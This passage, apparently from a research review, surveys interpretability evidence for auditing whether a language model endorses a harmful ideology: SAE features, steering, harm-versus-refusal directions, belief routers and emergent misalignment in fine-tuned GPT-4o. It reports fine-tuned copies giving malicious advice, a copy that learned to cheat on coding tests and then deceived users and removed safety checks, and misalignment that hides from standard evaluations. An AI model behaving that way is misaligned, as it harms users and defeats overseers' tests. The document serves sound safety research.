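Weng and colleagues trained their SAEs on questions and answers from the four domains, which should help with the problem of rare concepts. They also published a tool that shows which labelled features are active on each token of a text. In their example, a user asks about selling their daughter, features for trade and for human trafficking become active, and the model refuses. As with the methamphetamine request, a feature with an alarming name is active even though the model responds correctly.

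To find candidate features, Weng and colleagues had a model rewrite each query to remove one concept while changing the rest of the wording as little as possible. They kept features that were active on many of the original queries and few of the rewritten ones. This is a better contrast than comparing tracts with recipes, but the two versions of a query differ in whether the concept is present, not in anyone's stance towards it. A feature that responds equally to praise and condemnation of a terrorist group would easily meet the criterion, while one that responds only to praise might be active on too few of the original queries to be included in the catalogue.

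To look for features sensitive to stance, an auditor could reuse the method with endorsements rewritten as reports.

### Counting toxicity features to measure alignment

A single toxicity feature may not show that a model is badly aligned, but in *Less is Enough*, Li and colleagues treat a larger number of them as evidence of weaker alignment. The paper is mainly about improving training data, but an appendix compares three models by how many of their features GPT-4o mini rated as related to toxicity. Mistral 7B had the most in every category, from clearly to possibly toxic. Qwen2 7B had the fewest clearly toxic features, and Llama 3.1 8B came between them. The researchers infer that Mistral's weaker safety alignment lets toxic representations stay active, while Qwen's stronger alignment suppresses them.

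It isn't clear which features were counted. The text describes activated features, but the chart's caption describes missing ones. Elsewhere in the paper, "missing" features are those active on a large reference collection but absent from a small starting dataset, so a count of them would depend partly on that starting dataset.

The method records features while the model reads text that users provided. The reference collection for toxicity included conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers. One "toxic" feature responds to questions about whom to rob, and another to questions about cheating in exams. A well-aligned model needs to recognize such questions to refuse them, so having more toxicity features may instead mean that a model is better at recognizing toxicity.

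The paper tests recognition with a small classifier trained on each model's activations to detect toxic queries. It doesn't test alignment, so the ranking of the three models is an assumption. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) has relevant figures from a benchmark of dangerous medical questions, although it tested Qwen2.5 instead of Qwen2.

| Model | Clearly toxic features | Alignment, according to Li and colleagues | Toxicity detection (higher is better) | Medical benchmark (lower is safer) |
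|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Most | Weakest | 27.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | In between | Moderate | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 7B | Fewest | Strongest | 51.4 | 20.7 |

The evidence fits neither explanation well. Llama was far safer than Qwen on the medical questions, which contradicts the assumed ranking, though medical safety is only one part of alignment and the Qwen versions differ. The simple form of the rival explanation fits even less well, because Qwen had the fewest clearly toxic features and the best detection, while Mistral had the most such features and the worst detection. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, since two random rankings of three items agree one time in six.

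The number of features depends heavily on the dictionary. Weng and colleagues trained several SAEs on the same layer of the same model, changing only how many features could be active at once. With a limit of 20, they found 366 safety features. With 200 they found 1,160, with 1,000 they found 264, and with 2,000 they found none. The model's alignment was the same throughout. Larger dictionaries also split broad features into narrow ones. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary and eleven in their largest. Li and colleagues describe a single set of SAE settings, but those settings might still split toxicity into more features in Mistral than in Qwen.

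The recognition explanation could still be right in a more careful form, in which Qwen recognises toxicity with a few broad, dependable features while Mistral spreads the same information over many ambiguous ones. The paper's main result fits this version. When Li and colleagues wrote new training examples to activate the missing toxicity features, detection improved in all three models, from 51.4 to 68.2 in Qwen. In a separate comparison on Llama, examples built from randomly chosen features helped less. The features seem to carry information useful for recognising toxicity, even if counting them doesn't measure how well a model recognises it.

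Deciding between these explanations would require many models, SAEs that divide toxicity into features in comparable ways, and separate measurements of how well each model detects toxicity and how often it produces toxic answers in its own voice. If weak alignment explains the counts, models with more toxicity features should produce more toxic answers than other models that detect toxicity equally well. If the counts instead reflect recognition, models with more of these features should detect toxicity better than other models that are equally safe. The sample would have to include models in which better detection does not come with greater safety, because the two can improve together, as they did when researchers added 4chan posts to the training data.

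A moderation model that outputs only "toxic" or "not toxic" would be an especially useful test of the two explanations. It produces no toxic text, so it should have few toxicity features if the alignment explanation is right, but many if the recognition explanation is right.

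## Evidence from interventions on activations

Researchers can steer a model to find out what it does with its information about hatred. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues took a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on hatred and slurs, and clamped it at 20 times its highest recorded value. Claude then alternated between writing racist text and attacking itself for having written it, and at one point wrote that it "should be eliminated from the internet".

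### What the clamping experiment shows

The researchers changed the value of one feature, kept the part of the activations that the SAE can't rebuild as it was, and let the later layers run on the result. The activations *h* became

*h′* = *h* + (*c* − *fᵢ*)*dᵢ*

where *c* is the clamped value and, as before, *fᵢ* is the feature's normal value and *dᵢ* its direction. If the highest recorded value was 5, for example, then *c* was 100. The feature kept that value on every token, including the commas.

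The experiment shows that the feature can cause racist output. A large push in an arbitrary direction wouldn't have had the same effect. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, for example, made Claude claim to be the bridge.

The experiment doesn't show that Claude would write racist text without the clamp. Templeton and colleagues suggest that they may have forced the model to act against its training. They usually had to push features beyond their recorded maximum to get interesting results, perhaps because they changed one feature at a time, while related features are normally active together. But most of their experiments stayed within ten times that maximum. At around 100 times, a model tends to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

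The bridge experiment does not show that Claude had secretly believed it was a bridge, and the racist text calls for the same caution, even though some of it was in the first person. Any model that can recognise hateful writing probably has some direction that produces hateful writing when a researcher steers strongly enough along it. If the developer in the running example ran this experiment before and after retraining, the model might well write racist text both times, whether or not the retraining had worked.

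### What the self-condemnation is evidence for

Templeton and colleagues found Claude's response unnerving, partly because the self-criticism suggested "an internal conflict of sorts". There are less dramatic explanations.

The researchers clamped the feature to the same extreme value at every token, both when Claude was writing racist text and when it was condemning racism. That would be odd if the feature represented endorsement of racism, but less so if it represented hostile language toward any target, because Claude's remarks about itself were also hostile. In that case, the clamp may have helped produce both the racist text and the condemnation.

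Claude also reads its own earlier words as it writes, so its training may have led it to condemn a racist passage it had just produced, as it would if a user had written it. If so, Claude could still recognise racism with the clamp on, which is some evidence against endorsement. Or Claude may have been imitating an online argument in which one person posts something racist and another replies angrily. One of the quoted remarks calls the racist text the work of a "deplorable bot", which could be an assistant talking about itself or a forum user insulting a stranger.

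A control experiment could help decide between these explanations. The researchers could show the unclamped model the same racist passage, presented as its own earlier output. If the model condemned the passage in equally hateful terms, the clamp wouldn't be needed to explain the self-hatred. If it calmly disowned the passage, the clamp probably caused the hateful tone.

Researchers could also check another feature from the same study, one that is active on internal conflicts and dilemmas. In a separate experiment, Claude was asked to forget a word and wrote that it had. Clamping this feature to twice its maximum activation made Claude write the word and explain that it couldn't forget it. If the feature were active each time Claude's output switched from racism to self-condemnation, that would be better evidence of conflict than the wording alone, but still weak, because the feature is also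 active on other people's writing about their dilemmas.

### Steered activations that no prompt can produce

Steering almost certainly puts a model into an internal state that no prompt could produce, according to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026). At a given layer, each prompt puts the activations for its last token at one point in activation space. The number of possible prompts is finite, because a model can read only a limited amount of text, but the space is continuous, so prompts can't reach nearly all of it. Steering moves the activations off a point that a prompt can reach, and the chance that they land exactly on another is zero.

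Mishra and colleagues prove this for random directions and for directions found by subtracting averages. They also consider a direction chosen to make the steered activations match those of another prompt at one token. The match almost surely fails at the next token.

The proofs assume that the functions inside the network are smooth in a strict mathematical sense, and that the model started from random weights and then went through a finite amount of training. They also assume exact numbers, but real models round. A test on a model with heavily rounded numbers gave similar results, but the theorems don't cover that case. They also don't quite cover the hatred experiment, because they are about adding the same vector at every token, while clamping adds a different amount depending on the feature's normal value. The same reasoning probably applies to clamping.

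A more serious limitation is that the theorems are about exact matches. Adding a billionth of a steering direction would also produce activations that no prompt can produce, but with no practical effect. An auditor needs to know how far steered activations are from natural ones, and Mishra and colleagues leave the theory of that distance for future work.

Their experiments steered three small models, with about half a billion to slightly over a billion parameters, away from refusal or towards an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each. They then tried every token in the vocabulary to see which would produce activations closest to the steered ones. Without steering, this search recovered the original prompt exactly. With steering, it found no match even for the first token, and the nearest token was usually the one already in the prompt. So steering towards an evil persona left the model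 in a distorted version of the state produced by the original prompt, rather than in the state that some more sinister prompt would have produced.

The theorem is about activations, but two different internal states can lead to the same sentence. When the researchers filled a prompt with dozens of examples, Llama's answers changed in much the same way as under steering, while its activations moved further from the steered ones. So neither the theorem nor racist text from a clamped model shows whether a user could get the same text by typing a prompt. The same is true of steering along partisan directions.

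### Recognising harm and refusing to help

The hatred experiment made one change to the model's activations and looked at one kind of output. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that refuses a request represents the request's harmfulness separately from its refusal. They made two different changes to the activations and found a task on which the changes had opposite effects.

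Chat models put the user's instruction inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the instruction to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. Zhao and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the template. Both can carry information about the whole instruction, but the template seems to matter a lot for refusal. Without the template tokens, the share of harmful instructions refused fell from 96 to 59 percent for Llama 3 8B, from 100 to 85 percent for Llama 2 7B, and from 98 to 81 percent for Qwen2 7B.

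Usually a model refuses harmful instructions and accepts harmless ones, so a difference between the two groups could be about harm or about refusal. The researchers therefore collected the model's mistakes. These were harmful instructions it had accepted and harmless ones it had refused, such as a question about how to "strangle options", which is a way of trading on the stock market. For each mistake they calculated

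*s* = cos(*h*, average of refused harmful) − cos(*h*, average of accepted harmless)

where cos measures how closely two sets of activations point in the same direction. A positive *s* means that the instruction looks more like a refused harmful one.

At the end of the instruction, the mistakes were mostly grouped with instructions of the same harmfulness. Harmful instructions that were accepted had a positive *s* on average, and harmless ones that were refused had a negative *s*. At the end of the template, the signs were reversed, and the mistakes were grouped with instructions that had received the same response. So when Llama 3 refused to explain how to strangle options, it had probably represented the question as harmless a few tokens earlier.

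The researchers then found a direction at each position by subtracting average activations. The harm direction is the difference between harmful and harmless instructions at the last instruction token, and the refusal direction is the difference between refused and accepted instructions at the last template token.

The two directions had little in common, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 on Llama 2, where 1 would mean the same direction. Yet adding the harm direction to Llama 3's activations made it refuse 94 percent of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100 percent, each at its best layer. The harm direction was much less effective on the other two models.

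To separate the two, the researchers added a question to each instruction, asking whether the instruction could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The model therefore had to give an agreeable answer when it judged an instruction harmful, and answer "No" when it judged the instruction harmless.

| Steering of a harmless instruction | Usual response to the instruction | Usual answer to the question about harm |
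|---|---|---|
| None | Helps | "No" |
| Along the harm direction | Refuses more often | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Along the refusal direction | Refuses | Stays at "No" |

Subtracting the harm direction from harmful instructions had the opposite effect, and the model began to answer "No". Subtracting the refusal direction didn't.

The researchers didn't test the two directions in quite the same way. They added the harm direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to the whole input because it had almost no effect when added only to the instruction's tokens. They also had to word the question differently for different models. The refusal direction may do little more than make words like "No" more likely, but that fits their conclusion that it carries surface signals of refusal and not a judgment about harm.

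Recognising harm and refusing a request can therefore occur separately in models of this size. An assistant might recognise a request for a supremacist leaflet as harmful and write it anyway, because it has learned to do what users ask. Another might refuse because the request mentions race, and for the same reason refuse to help a teacher with a lesson on Nazism. Neither response shows whether the assistant endorses the ideology, but an auditor could use the same experimental design to test for endorsement. If a candidate direction represents endorsement, steering along it should change the assistant's answer to "Is the supremacist claim true?" from no to yes, and its answer to "Is the claim false?" from yes to no. It shouldn't change the answer to "Would the movement's critics accept the claim?" A direction that only makes the assistant more likely to say "yes" would fail this test.

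The harm direction itself would be a poor tool for the auditor because it varies with the kind of harm. Zhao and colleagues tried to make Qwen2 judge instructions about hate, harassment and violence harmless. Subtracting the direction for that category succeeded every time. Subtracting the average direction for all categories succeeded 52 percent of the time, and subtracting the direction for political campaigning succeeded 32 percent of the time. But the direction for adult content also succeeded every time, so the categories are less distinct than their names suggest.

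The direction also detected hateful statements less reliably than hateful requests. When the researchers used the harm reading as a detector on a public moderation dataset, it caught only 40 percent of the hateful texts with Qwen2 and 42 percent with Llama 3, compared with 82 percent with Llama 2. One of the texts the Qwen2 detector rated least harmful was an antisemitic claim that Jews had set up capitalism for their own benefit. Using a small number of examples from the same dataset raised the figures for Qwen2 and Llama 3 to over 90 percent. An auditor using the original detector might have wrongly concluded that these two models couldn't recognise antisemitism.

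### A slot for the claim and a router for whose claim it is

Harm and refusal both concern how the model treats a request. Endorsement also depends on who holds a view. Steele and colleagues come closest to a causal study of that, though on a much simpler topic, the colour of a cup.

In the main task, the model is given the text "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." It then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". A capable model completes the first with "blue" and the second with "red". The researchers put the two given sentences in random order so a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour. For models without chat training, the prompt also began with a few worked examples, worded differently from the test.

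The researchers looked for the part of the activations that controls the answer, using an interchange intervention. They ran the model on one text with the answer blue and on another, the donor, with the answer red. Then they copied a small part of the donor's activations into the first run and left everything else alone:

*h′* = *h* − *Ph* + *Ph*(donor)

*P* picks out a small subspace, such as eight dimensions out of several thousand. If copying that subspace changes the answer from blue to red, the subspace controls the colour. A search procedure adjusts *P* to make the copying work as well as possible, and the researchers then test *P* on new items. Copying a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect.

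They next used the subspace they had found for Anna's belief on the question about reality. The swap changed the answer about reality almost as well as it changed the answer about Anna, and the same was true in reverse. This shouldn't have happened if the model kept beliefs and facts in separate places. The transferred effect was 89 to 95 percent of the subspace's effect on its original question in Mistral 7B and three versions of Qwen2.5, and averaged 87 percent in OLMo-2 7B. The researchers call this subspace a *slot*. It holds the colour attributed to the cup but doesn't specify whether that colour is Anna's belief or the fact.

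The slot also holds beliefs that are not stated in the text. In another task, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it. The model has to infer that Carol thinks the cup is blue. A subspace found on stated beliefs gave the researchers a good deal of control over inferred ones, and vice versa. After chat training, however, Qwen's inferred beliefs were harder to control.

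Something else must therefore determine whether the model answers blue or red, and the researchers found it at the last token of the question. They took a second text, in which someone believes something about a different object of a different colour, and copied a small subspace of the activations from the end of its question into the end of a question about the cup. In all 90 test items, the model then answered with the colour that Anna believed the cup to be, not the colour of the other object, so the copied activations had not carried a colour over. When the researchers copied from a question about reality, the model answered with the cup's real colour. They call these subspaces *routers* because they select which view the model reports without supplying its content.

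The belief router and the reality router are separate. Using the wrong one had less than 30 percent of the right one's effect, the limit the researchers set before testing Mistral and OLMo-2. A router found with the word "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", but they checked this in only one model.

The main weakness of the hatred experiment is that the model might never use the direction unless forced to. A further control addresses this problem for the routers. When the researchers removed the belief router from an ordinary run, without copying anything in, OLMo-2's accuracy on questions about Anna's belief fell from 96 percent to zero. Removing the reality router cut its accuracy on questions about reality from 100 to 2 percent. Removing a random subspace, or the wrong router, made almost no difference. So the model does rely on the routers in normal operation.

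Copying a belief router into a question that was already about a belief should have changed nothing, but in Qwen it sometimes made the answer wrong. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models also met the researchers' own accuracy standard on only one of five samples of the task, though the 14-billion-parameter model met it on all five.

### From colours to ideologies

No one has run this experiment on supremacist claims, so the following example extrapolates from colour words. Suppose a model reads that a movement's leader believes white people ought to rule, and that in fact race gives nobody a right to rule. If ideological claims work the same way as colours, the model would put the leader's view in a slot it also uses for facts and other people's beliefs. An auditor who read only that slot would find the supremacist claim there. As with any detector of the claim alone, the reading would be much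 the same whether the view belonged to the leader, a character or the assistant.

To find out whose view it was, the auditor would need to look at the point where the model selects a view to report, which in a conversation might be the last token before the assistant answers a question about what it thinks. Even a thorough scan of the supremacist text itself would not show whose view it was.

The tokens of the claim may still carry some trace of who holds it. Steele and colleagues trained a probe on the activations at the colour words in one Qwen model, and it distinguished believed colours from real ones perfectly in nearly every layer, so the information was present outside the slot. But the probe may only have detected that the word "believes" came earlier in the sentence, which wouldn't help with a text where it is less clear who is speaking.

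The comparison with colours may not hold, because an ideology combines claims with values and hostility, which may not fit in one slot the way a single neutral word does. The study also had no assistant with a view of its own. "Reality" meant whatever the text presented as real, so the reality router isn't a router for the assistant's own voice, and nobody knows whether models have one. The hiring decision involves no stated claim to put in a slot and no question about anyone's opinion. However, Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that models use the same mechanism for fictional and hypothetical statements, which makes it a little more likely that it would extend to a propagandist in a novel.

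### A two-way causal test

If a model's endorsement of an ideology is separate from its knowledge of it, an auditor should be able to find one intervention that changes only the endorsement and another that changes only the knowledge. Neuropsychologists look for the same pattern, called a double dissociation, to show that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

For an assistant that had been giving supremacist answers, the results should look like this:

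| What the auditor measures | After the intervention on stance | After the intervention on knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own view of the claim that white people ought to rule | Changes | Stays the same |
| Rankings of job applicants who differ only in apparent race | Change | Stay the same |
| Explaining what the movement taught | Stays as good | Gets worse |
| Recognising a leaflet written in coded language | Stays as good | Gets worse |
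| Predicting how a believer would answer a question | Stays as good | Gets worse |

Neither intervention alone is enough to show that the assistant endorses the ideology. If the supremacist answers stop, the auditor may have removed the assistant's ability to discuss the subject at all. If the assistant can no longer recall the movement's history but still gives the same answers, that shows only that the answers didn't depend on recalling it.

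The intervention on knowledge can't remove everything, because an assistant can't act on a claim it doesn't represent. The auditor would have to leave the claim about white rule in place and remove other knowledge, such as the movement's leaders, slogans and coded terms. This makes the test asymmetric, but it still separates the kind of knowledge a historian needs from the disposition that worries the auditor.

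The stance intervention is also hard to make precise. Goyal and Daumé distinguish three ways steering should be specific: it should preserve fluency and unrelated abilities, preserve behaviour closely related to the target, and keep doing so on unfamiliar kinds of input. For this audit, the related behaviour would include refuting the ideology and playing a propagandist in a story at a user's request.

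Existing attempts to change a model's disposition while leaving its knowledge intact often fall short. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), steering a model to refuse harmful requests also made it refuse more harmless ones and damaged its recall of facts. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes suppressed them in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models, which include assistants. Anthropic steered 29 features related to social bias, measuring both bias and general ability each time, and called the results mixed, with success only within a certain range of steering strengths.

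Steering can make a model's output less biased just by making it incoherent. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (Dubey, 2025) steered GPT-2 Large, an old model, away from bias. Given an opening that said women are not suitable for something, the steered model continued with a meaningless phrase about recruiting Afghans and the date 1998.

Broken rankings would be harder to notice. Suppose the assistant puts the white applicant first in 80 of 100 pairs with equal qualifications, and the better-qualified applicant first in 95 of 100 pairs with unequal qualifications. After a successful intervention, the figures might be 50 and 95. If they were 50 and 50, the assistant would be ranking at random, and an auditor who looked only at the first figure would think the racism had gone.

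Of the two causal studies, the one by Steele and colleagues comes closer to showing that each of two things can be changed without the other. Swapping the slot changed the colour but not the choice of view, and swapping the router did the opposite. Zhao and colleagues could change refusal without changing the judgment of harm, but in Llama 3 changing the judgment also led to more refusals, as one would expect if the model bases its refusals partly on that judgment. Endorsement of an ideology might likewise depend partly on knowledge of it, so a knowledge intervention that also affected the assistant's own answers wouldn't prove that knowledge and endorsement were the same thing.

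A negative result would also be hard to interpret. If the auditor removes a suspected endorsement direction and the biased rankings continue, the direction may have had nothing to do with endorsement, or the model may have a second mechanism that produces the same decision.

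## Evidence from comparing a model before and after a change

Unlike steering, retraining changes a model's weights, and the developer in the running example should have copies of the assistant from before and after retraining. Both copies probably know much the same history and recognise much the same propaganda, so comparing them should cancel out much of what they merely represent. The remaining differences are a better clue to a changed disposition than anything an auditor finds in one copy alone.

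The best-known comparison of this kind started with a well-behaved assistant and made it worse.

### How bad advice changed GPT-4o

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave maliciously in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training it further on a small dataset. They trained some copies on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers, and others on wrong advice in one of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For comparison, they also trained copies on correct answers.

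They then asked each copy 44 questions that might draw out bad behaviour, and GPT-4o graded the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on each kind of bad advice had a similar effect. Training on insecure code had a weaker effect, and the copies trained on correct answers stayed aligned.

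The grader's instructions classify explicitly racist statements as misaligned, along with endorsements of murder, theft and dictatorship, so a model could get a high score without saying anything racist. None of the study's training sets taught a supremacist ideology, so applying its results to supremacism is an extrapolation.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

To find out what had changed internally, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the base model behind GPT-4o. They ran the 44 questions through the model before and after the bad fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most.

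Next they steered the original GPT-4o along each of the 1,000 features at the same strength. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment, adjusted the strength for each so that at most 10 percent of the answers were incoherent, and then selected the ten with the strongest effects. Steering towards any of these ten made the original model misaligned, and steering away from them reduced misalignment in the copies trained on bad data.

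The steering was necessary because a rise in activity says little about what a feature does. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on four open models. They compared each misaligned copy with a copy trained on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the subject would cancel out:

*Δᵢ* = *Zᵢ*(misaligned copy) − *Zᵢ*(aligned copy)

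Here *Zᵢ* is the average activity of feature *i* on the test questions. Most of the features with the largest changes seemed, from their labels, unrelated to alignment. The researchers picked about 30 suspicious features per model and steered along them, and only a fifth caused misalignment. The size of a feature's rise did not predict how well steering along it caused misalignment. If a "racism" feature becomes more active after retraining, the auditor has found something to test, but can't yet conclude that the assistant has become more racist.

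### When the feature is active and for whom

Wang and colleagues named the most powerful of their ten features "toxic persona". In ordinary web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable people. The passages included a dialogue in which two German airmen joke about their attacks in the Second World War, and a news report about the Ernies, Australian awards that single out sexist remarks by public figures.

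Such passages resemble both the historian's report and the propagandist's speech. The feature came from a dictionary trained on the base model before anyone trained that model on bad advice, and it is active on texts whose authors may detest the people they quote. In chat logs, the feature was especially active on *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get an assistant to break its rules. It was most active on jailbreaks that give the assistant a new, rule-breaking character, and it separated these from ordinary instructions with an AUC of 0.96.

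After the bad training, the feature became more active when the assistant was asked questions, even though nobody had asked the assistant to play a villain. In the fields studied, the feature's average rise in activity across the 44 questions separated all the misaligned copies from all the aligned ones. When the researchers steered the original GPT-4o towards the feature, the model answered like a comically evil character. When asked which historical events it would change, it proposed enslaving and killing more of North America's native population.

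Both the good and bad copies of the model have a toxic persona feature, so finding the feature does not distinguish them. An auditor can learn more by checking when it is active and whose speech the model is producing at the time. Strong activity is expected while the assistant summarises a propagandist's speech, but it would be suspicious while the assistant ranks job applicants or suggests a recipe.

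Two further results support the idea that the assistant had taken on a character. After Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers, the models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in the thinking they write out before answering. And steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made the wrong advice in the training sets more probable and almost all the sets of correct advice less probable. This suggests how narrow training could have a broad effect. A villain is likely to give harmful advice, so training the assistant on such advice could make it more like a villain in other ways too.

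The researchers' activity averages can include the assistant's answer as well as the user's question. If the answer is villainous, some of the activity may come from the model processing its own words. An auditor could avoid this by recording the activations at the end of the question, before the answer begins.

### Where the persona comes from

To find text that might have taught models these personas, Vetter and colleagues also ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features that caused misalignment. Many of the top documents described fictional villains or people who dominate others, but some were first-person accounts of abuse. A feature can evidently respond to a victim's testimony as well as to the abuser's point of view.

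Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, even after the researchers cleaned up the documents and added matching questions. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 percent, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 27B on these raised its misalignment rate to 10.4 percent, with under 10 percent of answers incoherent. When the questions and answers were inspired by random documents instead, the model's misalignment rate was 4 percent.

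They suggest that fine-tuning "binds" a persona learned in pretraining to the assistant's role. That would explain why the persona is harmless until the assistant starts speaking as that character. It is still unclear why the machine-written examples worked better, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

Changing the pretraining data may not prevent a model from becoming misaligned after fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that four models with different pretraining, including one pretrained on filtered data, all became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

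*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) offers a rival to the binding explanation, proposing that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to represent different characters. Costa and Vicente had models answer questionnaires while playing various personas. After harmful training, the answers became more extreme and varied more when the researchers repeated a question. In one large model, activations also varied less from persona to persona. Both explanations may be partly right, since a model could acquire a villainous default persona and also become worse at playing other characters. If the damage is general, an auditor who follows a single feature will miss much of it.

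An auditor should also look for features that have become less active. In the study by Vetter and colleagues, bad training suppressed features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. In Llama, strengthening a feature for the assistant's role reduced misalignment after bad medical training from 22.9 to 1.7 percent.

### Persona vectors

An auditor can compare two copies of a model without a feature dictionary. In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, directions for character traits such as evilness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that each vector is a difference of means and can be produced automatically from a description of the trait. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), the researchers found that a model's movement along a vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much it then showed the trait. They proposed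 using the vectors to check data before training. They also found that training on maths problems with invalid solutions, which a filter for hateful text would have passed, made a model more inclined to evil.

Evilness is much broader than supremacism, so an auditor would need to make a new vector from a description of a white supremacist. If the auditor made it using examples from a model told to act like one, the vector might only detect role-playing, as the deception probes seemed to. Comparing two copies of the model reduces this problem, because neither is told to play a supremacist during the test. A shift along the vector would mean that the assistant's ordinary state had moved closer to its state when told to play one.

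A single direction may also reveal little about which ideology is involved. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, subtracted average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. The resulting directions were very similar in models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice and dangerous sports advice, with cosine similarities above 0.8. Removing one direction made models trained on the other kinds of data behave better too. An auditor could use such a direction to detect general misalignment, but not to distinguish an assistant that endorses white supremacy from one that is misaligned in another way.

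Soligo and colleagues also trained a model to give bad advice in one area without becoming generally misaligned, by penalising changes to its behaviour elsewhere. An assistant that discriminates only when ranking applicants might be similar. Its general "evil" reading could stay normal while it kept rejecting Black applicants.

### A warning at 5 percent bad data

Wang and colleagues also trained copies of GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5 percent of the answers were incorrect, although the copies still scored 0 percent for misalignment. Measured misalignment appeared at 25 percent incorrect answers for health advice and 75 percent for code.

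The researchers suggest that such features could give an early warning, and another of their experiments supports this. A copy of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests scored 0 percent on the usual questions, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a copy that had not learned to cheat. Other tests then showed that the cheating copy was more likely to deceive users and remove safety checks.

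Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) provide further support in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained models on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations, and the models seemed well behaved on standard questions. But when told to format their answers as Python strings, which resembles the coding data, even models whose training data was only 5 percent insecure code gave some misaligned answers. The 0 percent in the earlier study might therefore have come from asking the wrong questions. However, nobody measured the toxic persona feature in these later models, and the harmless data was different.

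The early warning could also be a false alarm. Wang and colleagues didn't show that the copies trained on 5 percent bad data ever misbehaved, and the misaligned copies were trained on a larger share of bad examples. The feature might rise a little whenever a model learns from some bad advice, whether or not this affects its answers on other topics. To find out how often the warning is wrong, researchers would need to train many copies on such mixtures and test them on much more varied questions, including ones that resemble the bad data.

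The researchers also chose this feature using their knowledge of which copies were misaligned, which a developer looking for an unknown fault wouldn't have. The researchers partly addressed this by ranking the features again using only the fine-tuning data, and the toxic persona feature came 58th out of 2.1 million. An auditor reading down the list would have reached it fairly soon, but would still have had to test the model's behaviour to learn what the feature did.

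Low activity in the toxic persona feature doesn't prove that a model behaves well either. Some copies fine-tuned on human-written answers gave bad responses even though the feature was not very active. Wang and colleagues think this was a different effect, because those copies were also becoming incoherent.

For an assistant with a history of supremacist answers, a rising feature would justify more testing, even if the assistant's hiring decisions had so far been fair. The rise alone wouldn't be enough to conclude that the assistant had become a supremacist again.

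### What 35 training steps repaired

Wang and colleagues then tried to repair a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Fine-tuning it on secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1 percent in 35 training steps, using little more than a hundred examples. The remaining 0.1 percent was one ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing misalignment to 0.5 percent.

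This is encouraging for a developer, but the repair was less complete than the main score indicated. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours took much longer than 35 steps to fade, and some had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The copy repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the copy repaired with secure code. In the health-advice copy, the toxic persona feature was less active after the repair but still above its original level. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject may mainly suppress the broader misalignment, while training on the original subject does more to reverse the change.

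Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then tested a longer repair by training it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The resulting model passed the standard questions but gave misaligned answers slightly more often when the prompt resembled the coding data. The table compares this training with three other kinds that also produced models that looked safe.

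| Model and training | Misaligned answers to standard questions | Misaligned answers when the prompt resembles the bad data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless examples | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with harmless conversations | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, recipes of which 20% are fish dishes containing poison | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip |
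| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% on average |

A rate of 0.41 percent is low, so the repair removed most of the problem, even on the harder test. The other rows are more worrying because a developer who used only the standard questions would have seen almost nothing wrong.

The developer in the running example should therefore test the retrained assistant on prompts that resemble the data behind its old supremacist answers. If those answers came from imitating a particular forum, for instance, the tests should include posts in that forum's format. The auditor should take internal readings on the same prompts, since a feature that is inactive in ordinary conversation might become active on them.

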